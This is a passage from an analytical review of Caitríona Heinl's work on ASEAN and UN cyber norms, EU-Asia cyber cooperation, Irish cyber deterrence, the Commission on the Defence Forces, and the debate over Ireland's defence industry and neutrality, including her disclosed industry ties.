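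Heinl reports practitioners' concerns that diplomatic channels might be too slow for a cyber incident and that there could be too many hotlines. Some officials thought the discussion overstated the military's importance, since most threats are criminal. Others expected crisis mechanisms to work among like-minded countries but not between adversaries, and pointed to the troubled US-China working group. In response, she proposed starting with pairs or small groups of countries that trust each other and extending the practice later, which is realistic but leaves the most dangerous relationships until last.

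Much of this material comes from a closed roundtable in Singapore in November 2014, which Heinl helped to organise and the Dutch defence ministry supported. Readers can't tell who held which view or how many participants shared it. The report is more useful as a record of officials' concerns than as evidence that the proposed measures would prevent a conflict.

ASEAN's defence ministers now have their own cybersecurity centre, also in Singapore. According to Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman's *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* (2026), another RSIS paper, it runs a Telegram channel and a platform on which ASEAN militaries exchange unclassified information about malicious software. In April 2026 it held its first workshop on cyber norms for the region's armed forces, with the UN's disarmament research institute. Heinl had called for contacts of this kind. But the defence centre is strictly military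 and the Regional CERT strictly civilian, and Abdul Rahman finds that civilian and military defenders may work in parallel because they lack trust and use different terms. Heinl and her co-authors found the same division inside states in 2015. Abdul Rahman wants ASEAN's coordinating committee to explore links between the Regional CERT and the military response teams.

### UN norms after the failure of 2017

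The GGE that met in 2016 and 2017 ended without agreement. Heinl considered what this meant for Asia in *Can ASEAN Continue to Improve Cybersecurity in the Region and Beyond?* (2018), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Policymakers were looking for other ways to make progress, and ASEAN and the Regional Forum were obvious candidates. States had already agreed on eleven norms in 2015, and a regional body could help its members apply those norms without renegotiating them.

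She was cautious about how far cooperation could go. ASEAN planned to discuss its cyber strategy among telecommunications ministers, who she thought were not the best people to settle security questions. Some governments doubted they had the capacity to commit to the norms, and others had committed without being sure they could follow through. As more officials learned about the subject, they brought more national viewpoints, which made consensus harder. She still welcomed their involvement, but it means that the training she usually recommends to support such agreements may slow them down at first.

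ASEAN endorsed the eleven norms in principle in 2018, and Heinl partly credited workshops that had helped governments work out their own positions. In the same period, the United States and Russia put competing proposals to the UN, which led to a new GGE and to the OEWG. Several Southeast Asian states did not regard the two as incompatible. Heinl saw this as typical ASEAN pragmatism, which kept these states on good terms with both sides but could not resolve the two sides' disagreements.

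In 2018 she wrote a submission to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs on how to implement the supply-chain norm, which also covers the spread of malicious tools and techniques. Elsewhere she made a regional proposal for each half of the norm. The "cyber-secured zone" she proposed in 2013 would have given buyers some assurance about products made in Southeast Asia. In the 2018 article she suggested that an EU-ASEAN working group look at export controls on malware. Such controls are hard to draw up because a criminal breaking into a bank and a consultant hired to test the bank's defences may use the same software. The word "reasonable" in the norm also leaves each government to judge its own efforts.

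Southeast Asia's scam centres show how a norm that depends on goodwill can fail. States are supposed to prevent the misuse of information technology on their territory, yet large online fraud operations persist in several ASEAN countries. Tran reports allegations that local authorities ignored them in return for personal gain. Heinl mostly attributed weak implementation to a lack of knowledge and capacity, and ASEAN has taken a similar approach. In February 2025, for example, it published a checklist for implementing the norms, but this is little use against officials who profit from the crime. Police cooperation can help. *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* (Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa, 2026) describes a joint operation by Singapore and Cambodia in 2025 against scammers in Phnom Penh, which required Cambodia's consent, in keeping with ASEAN's rule of non-interference.

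In a 2020 working paper for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, Heinl discussed extending confidence-building measures to all states. Regional measures leave gaps between regions. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), for example, had agreed measures for its own members, but these gave a Southeast Asian government no contact in a European one. Heinl had already suggested in 2018 that the OSCE, the Regional Forum and the Organization of American States work more closely together.

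The OEWG launched a global directory of government contact points in May 2024. The directory is not public, and Tran could not find out whether ASEAN members had named contacts. The Regional CERT is also building a network of contacts, but they are experts and organisations that cannot speak for a government when two states are close to conflict.

*Cyber Confidence Building Measures*, from the think tank interface, argues that such arrangements matter because attacks are hard to trace and attackers may make them look like another state's work. Contact points do little about espionage, since a state that has hacked a neighbour's foreign ministry has good reason to deny it. Heinl's case is therefore strongest for accidents and for attacks blamed on the wrong state.

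The OEWG finished its work in July 2025. In its final report, states agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, with its first meeting scheduled for March 2026. Governments no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years, but the norms remain voluntary and the legal questions are still open. In a June 2013 commentary, Heinl had urged ASEAN to adopt a common position on cyber issues, or at least a position paper. By November 2025, only two of its members, Singapore and Thailand, had published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace, while the EU and the African Union had each adopted a common position.

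### What Europe can offer

Heinl thought ASEAN could borrow particular tools from the EU, though she never presented the EU as a finished model. Her 2013 paper notes that only ten of its 27 members had a national cybersecurity strategy in mid-2012. One tool ASEAN could borrow was an agency like the EU's network security agency, which advises governments and helps them run exercises without taking over their responsibilities. The EU was also offering to help train police, judges and technicians abroad. By 2019 she had also suggested that the Singapore centre might study the *cyber diplomacy toolbox*, the EU's set of joint diplomatic responses to malicious cyber activity.

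The EU has less to offer on military matters. It has no standing forces, and cyber defence belongs to its member states, whose capabilities differ widely. In her 2015 report, Heinl also reported a complaint from the region that the EU worried too much about China and neglected other rising Asian powers. She noted that the most active Europe-Asia cooperation was between individual states. In 2019 she wrote a piece for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation on deepening the EU's cyber relationship with Singapore. Singapore is a sensible place to start because its centre is open to outside partners and reaches officials from every ASEAN country.

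Her work for EU Cyber Direct, a project of the EU Institute for Security Studies, was largely about dialogue. In 2019 she co-wrote *Pathways to Change*, a paper for the EU's consultations with the GGE, and that December she attended a workshop in Tokyo on how the EU and Japan might respond jointly to malicious cyber activity. The Azure Forum also lists a closed EU-India dialogue in New Delhi in April 2022, where participants compared positions on cybersecurity cooperation. The public notice attributes no views to anyone, so it shows only her continuing interest in the subject.

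Heinl identified political values as the main obstacle to cooperation, since many ASEAN governments disagree with the EU about controlling online content and about state sovereignty. In 2018 she expected this to hamper training projects with the EU or Australia more than cooperation with China, and she thought a more isolationist United States would leave China freer to act in the region. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Southeast Asian Perspectives on Cyber Security* (2025) describes ASEAN's approach as "selective hedging", which means working with each outside power where it suits ASEAN's interests. It also finds that ASEAN values cybersecurity mainly because it supports economic growth. An EU offer to train technicians or secure a supply chain fits that approach well, but an invitation to take sides on how states should govern the internet probably does not.

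## What has she argued about Ireland's defence, neutrality and technology?

Heinl has argued that Ireland should strengthen its cyber defences, gather more intelligence of its own and plan openly for a defence industry. She has made these arguments within Ireland's policy of *military neutrality*, which means not joining military alliances, though in 2026 she asked whether EU defence plans were still compatible with that policy. Little of this work is about AI. Her links to the defence industry are directly relevant to her most recent proposals.

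### Deterrence for a small neutral state

The Irish Defence Forces (2019) published Heinl's article *National cyber deterrence and the Irish Defence Forces' contribution* in their annual review that December. *Deterrence* means persuading opponents that an action would do them more harm than good. A state can make the action unlikely to succeed, which strategists call *deterrence by denial*, or threaten punishment. A small state outside any alliance can't threaten much on its own, and most of Heinl's eight proposals concern resilience, intelligence, staff and diplomacy.

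She begins with *resilience*, the ability to prepare for cyber incidents, respond to them and recover. Resilience also gives a government more political freedom, since a government that trusts its own networks can expel another country's diplomats with less fear of retaliation. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, a former deputy director of Irish military intelligence warned that Russia might cut off electricity or water if Ireland expelled Russian diplomats.

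Punishing attackers requires identifying them, and technical evidence is often not enough, partly because many attackers now use the same commercially available tools. Heinl therefore wanted a debate about collecting more intelligence of every kind, including from human sources and intercepted signals. She thought a decision to blame another state would be more legitimate if it relied mainly on Irish agencies. This would be demanding for a small state, and she does not estimate the cost. It also conflicts somewhat with her advice to protect Ireland's reputation for restrained surveillance, which she thought attracted technology companies. She acknowledges that any new intelligence structures would have to take that reputation into account.

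She looked mainly to the EU to punish serious cyberattacks. In May 2019 the EU had given itself the power to impose sanctions for them. She was more cautious about an American plan for a coalition of states to respond jointly. She wrote that Ireland could probably join if its interests matched, but that it should avoid seeming to drift into a military or intelligence alliance, because that would damage its reputation as an honest broker.

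Heinl suggested that Irish officials examine whether credible deterrence requires the ability to take offensive action in cyberspace, and how to explain such an ability to people worried about neutrality. She did not recommend acquiring this ability, which Britain, the Netherlands and Australia openly say they have.

Under the government's 2015 defence policy, Ireland's Defence Forces protected their own networks and helped civilian agencies in an emergency. They were in no position to launch cyberattacks. They normally lent two people to the National Cyber Security Centre, but in July 2019 a newspaper reported that they had closed their own cyber unit for lack of staff. Heinl doubted that they could still defend their own networks, let alone help in a national crisis. She urged the state to treat skilled personnel as a critical asset but said little about pay, although she knew that private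 companies were hiring these people away.

The article is clearer about what the Defence Forces lacked than about what their wider role should be. She mostly raises questions about that role, including whether soldiers should fight opponents in cyberspace, protect power stations and hospitals, or mainly coordinate between agencies. The United States had decided to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile operations before they reach American networks, and she noted that others might see this as pre-emptive. She favours close civil-military cooperation, an idea she takes largely from a 2018 conference at Wilton Park, a British government forum.

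### Keeping what works

In *Developing an effective security strategy in Ireland*, a March 2020 commentary for the Institute of International and European Affairs, Heinl warned that people sometimes use cyber threats to argue for radical change. She wanted to reform what was failing and keep what worked. She listed "a militarily neutral/non-aligned defence policy" among the Irish interests that a security strategy should support.

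She saw the beginnings of an "Irish way" in the country's record on data protection and proportionate surveillance. Ireland's reputation for national security and cybersecurity was much weaker, and she wanted to repair it without losing those two strengths. She thought the state could publish more about threats, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does, and make better use of Irish experts in AI and machine learning. She had the impression that state agencies often overlooked these experts, but she gives no example.

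In both pieces, Heinl complains that Ireland had no national security strategy to guide its cyber policy. In March 2020 she thought the government was about to publish its first, but in her February 2026 report she noted that it still had not done so.

### The Commission on the Defence Forces

According to the Azure Forum's *Commission on the Defence Forces*, Heinl joined the Commission in December 2020, and its task was to consider the capabilities, structures and staffing of the permanent and reserve forces for the near future and beyond 2030. The Commission's recommendations are collective, not her personal views.

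The Commission on the Defence Forces (2022) offered the government three levels of ambition. The first would largely keep existing capabilities. The second would fill the most serious gaps. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that it would bring radar, stronger military intelligence and cyber defence, more aircraft, and double crews for a fleet of nine ships. The third would match the forces of similar-sized European countries, with at least 12 ships, a squadron of combat aircraft, and a budget two and a half to three times as large. The Commission recommended moving to the second level soon and holding a fuller debate about anything higher.

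The Commission's report contained 130 recommendations, counting the smaller ones. The Department of Defence (2022) acknowledged in its response that the Commission had found existing policy promised more than the state was paying for. The Commission's main proposal on cyber defence was a joint command. BreakingNews.ie's *Government advised to set up military cyber command centre*, written before the report came out, described a body that would draw personnel from the army, navy and air corps and employ civilian experts. Military sources expected the government to agree because a ransomware attack had crippled the health service in 2021.

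The government chose the second level and agreed to raise annual defence spending from about €1.1 billion to €1.5 billion by 2028. The Department of Defence's *Tánaiste welcomes publication of Detailed Implementation Plan* (2023) announced a plan for reaching that level. In January 2025 a new government promised to move to the third level "as quickly as possible", but Heinl noticed that its programme no longer gave 2028 as the date for reaching the second.

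By spring 2026 the results were mixed. An Cosantóir (2026), the Defence Forces' magazine, reported that the Defence Forces had formally established the Joint Cyber Defence Command in 2025. That is a clear advance on 2019, though a new command can still be short of staff. In February 2026, the Government of Ireland's *New Strategic Framework and Updated Detailed Implementation Plan for Defence Forces* (2026) set new timelines for the recommendations, many of them later than before. According to the Irish Examiner's *Key Defence Forces projects delayed in new government implementation plan*, a first anti-drone capability slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to September 2026, and further anti-drone development moved from 2025 to "post 2028".

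### Hybrid threats and a passing mention of AI

On 16 May 2023 Heinl spoke about *hybrid threats* to the foreign affairs and defence committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. In a hybrid threat, a hostile actor combines several kinds of pressure, often covertly. For example, a state might break into an election office's computers, leak altered documents and pay people to spread them. Heinl told the committee that the term has no agreed definition, and that Ireland needs a shared understanding before it can design a response (Oireachtas, 2023).

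She mainly criticised Ireland for having useful measures but no national strategy connecting them, a gap the Commission had also found. She recommended regular threat assessments and better intelligence and coordination across government, using Finland as a detailed example. She wanted the government to publish reliable information in peacetime so that people would know where to look in a crisis. She also recommended support for independent research organisations. This is a reasonable way to give the public more than one trusted source, but the Azure Forum is one of these organisations and could benefit.

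Heinl mentioned AI in one sentence of her opening statement, as an example of an emerging trend. She said it could be a powerful information tool for targeting societies and political establishments, because it affects the content, speed and volume of what people receive. Her concern here was influence on people, whereas in 2014 she had worried about software agents acting on computers. She proposed nothing specific to AI. A press report on the hearing, Sherlock (2023), was headlined *Oireachtas committee warned of 'arms race' with AI technologies*, but her opening statement contains no such warning.

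Her 2026 report on the defence industry mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that could change warfare. No fuller statement by her on AI since May 2023 has turned up, although she could easily have made one at a closed seminar or on an unrecorded panel.

Heinl contributed, with Matthew O'Neill and Mark Williams, to a chapter on Ireland for a 2022 Australian study of who should regulate technology. The Azure Forum describes Zoe Stanley-Lockman's 2021 article on governing AI as a discussion of what is at stake and who is responsible for shaping the rules. Trisha Ray wrote for the forum that year about technology cooperation between India and Australia.

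### A plan for the defence industry

In her February 2026 report, Heinl asks how a small, neutral EU state should govern its defence industry. She uses Ireland as a case study, drawing on policy documents, spending data, earlier research and press reports. She concludes that Ireland has a defence industry but no strategy for it, and that the state should redesign its whole approach.

She has a direct interest in that conclusion. The Azure Forum discloses that it has been secretariat and adviser to the Irish Defence and Security Association (IDSA), the industry's trade body, since 2021. Heinl adds in the report's first endnote that she co-founded the association and has been one of its acting executives since July 2024. When she writes that "bodies such as IDSA" have recommended a national strategy, her endnote cites a policy brief she wrote for IDSA herself, so that recommendation is not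 independent support for hers.

The Phoenix also points to her earlier work as an associate partner at Vedette, a consultancy that received €30,012 for its part in the 2020 study of a defence research unit. She joined the Commission three months later. This shows how few defence experts Ireland has, but it is not evidence that anyone paid for a recommendation.

The size of Ireland's defence industry depends heavily on how it is defined. Dee (2022), in *Taking Stock of Ireland's Defence Industry*, a study that IDSA commissioned and Heinl edited, counted about 548 foreign and domestic firms active in the field, including some in construction. Exports of military and dual-use goods were worth roughly €2.4 billion. Military exports alone came to €108.5 million in 2020, so nearly all of the total was dual-use goods, which also have civilian uses. An encryption product can count as dual-use even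 if the customer is a bank. Heinl calls for a proper survey of the sector, which makes sense because these figures are a poor basis for a strategy.

Ireland also gets little back from the European Defence Fund, which pays companies and universities in several countries to develop military technology together. Ireland is contributing about €150 million for 2021 to 2027. In the first two years, Irish participants received €11.6 million, most of it for universities. If Ireland paid in evenly, that was about a quarter of its contribution for those years. Heinl says one practical obstacle is that Ireland has no security clearance system for staff and premises, a gap the government had promised to fix.

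She mainly recommends that Ireland publish an industrial strategy and adopt an *industrial participation policy*, which would require foreign suppliers to involve local firms. For example, a company selling radar to Ireland might have to train Irish engineers to maintain it. Under EU law, the government would have to justify such conditions on security grounds rather than by jobs or economic growth. A minister told the Irish senate in January 2026 that work on local participation was under way.

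For a trade association executive, Heinl is restrained about the economic benefits of higher defence spending. She writes that it may do little for Irish companies, especially if the state buys the equipment abroad. She is less careful when she compares budgets, because she does not adjust for the multinational profits that inflate Irish GDP. Irish defence spending was 0.24 per cent of GDP in 2024, the lowest share in the EU, but the inflated GDP figure exaggerates how far Ireland lags behind.

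She sees the best prospects in Ireland's civilian technology companies and research institutes, whose products might have defence uses. She wants the government to approach small firms directly, as Cyprus did, because many don't know the opportunity exists. She mentions AI only once and doesn't discuss which military uses of it Irish firms should develop or refuse. She also doesn't return to the problem of controlling autonomous systems, which was central to her earlier work.

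In *Ireland does not need an arms industry — it needs capability*, Paul Davis of Dublin City University proposes the narrower aim of steady investment in the technological, cyber and maintenance skills that let a small state act independently. Much of his proposal overlaps with Heinl's programme, but it depends less on selling to foreign armies.

### The dispute over neutrality

Heinl does not call for Ireland to end its neutrality or join NATO in any of her main texts on Irish defence. According to The Phoenix, she described Ireland at a summer school in 2022 as an outlier in defence, NATO and EU policy. In 2026 she wanted an industrial strategy that was compatible with neutrality and included explaining to the public what the industry is for.

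Critics of closer EU defence cooperation have a strong argument, and some of the evidence for it is in Heinl's report. Twenty-three of the 27 EU members belong to NATO, and the European Commission said in its 2025 defence plan that EU money and rules will help those 23. Irish contributions therefore help develop equipment for an alliance that Ireland has chosen not to join. Heinl asks whether this amounts to "de facto military alignment" but does not answer. In July 2025 a parliamentary committee worried about what the EU's new defence loans would mean for neutrality.

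The critics' other main concern is exports. Fahy, who wrote about a government forum on security policy where Heinl spoke in June 2023, argues that a neutral country should not export any technology that helps militarisation, and should avoid spending public money on many dual-use surveillance tools. Otherwise, Irish parts could end up in wars that Ireland has stayed out of. Most of Ireland's military exports in 2020 went to the United States. A larger industry would also give future governments an economic reason not to offend foreign armies.

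Fahy also objects to the NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which Ireland belongs to. He fears that a military body might keep software flaws secret for use against an enemy, and would prefer a publicly funded civilian body. Heinl and her co-authors described much the same conflict of interest in 2015, but she praised the centre's training in 2019. On military AI, Fahy wants states to use the police and the courts to stop companies from building dangerous systems, rather than join an arms race.

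Some of the anger is about who decides policy. Fahy thought the forum's cyber panel was one-sided and regretted that the government had rejected a citizens' assembly. The peace campaigners of StoP (2023) complained that recent policy ignored Article 6 of the Irish constitution, which gives the people the final say on national policy. Neutrality still has political force. RUSI's *A New President, Neutrality and an EU Presidency* (2025) describes Catherine Connolly, who won the presidential election that October, as a champion of neutrality.

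The government defines neutrality narrowly, as staying out of military alliances and mutual defence arrangements, a definition that allows joint EU projects. Byrne (2025), in *Speech by Minister Byrne at IIEA Symposium on National Security and Resilience*, defended these projects as a way to learn from other countries and protect seabed infrastructure. The government also plans to change the "triple lock", which requires approval from the UN, the government and parliament before Ireland sends larger numbers of troops abroad. *The Art of Defending*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, listed the bill to change it as a priority for early 2026. Heinl does not discuss the bill in her report.

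Heinl replies to the critics that neutral countries can have defence industries. She points to Austria and Switzerland, and to Finland and Sweden before they joined NATO, and quotes a 2018 pamphlet in which Fine Gael, a party now in government, called the supposed incompatibility a "myth". These examples show that a country can make weapons for decades without joining an alliance, but they don't address Fahy's concern about where the weapons go. Heinl suggests measures to promote exports and says the strategy must fit Irish law, but she proposes no new limits on who may buy.
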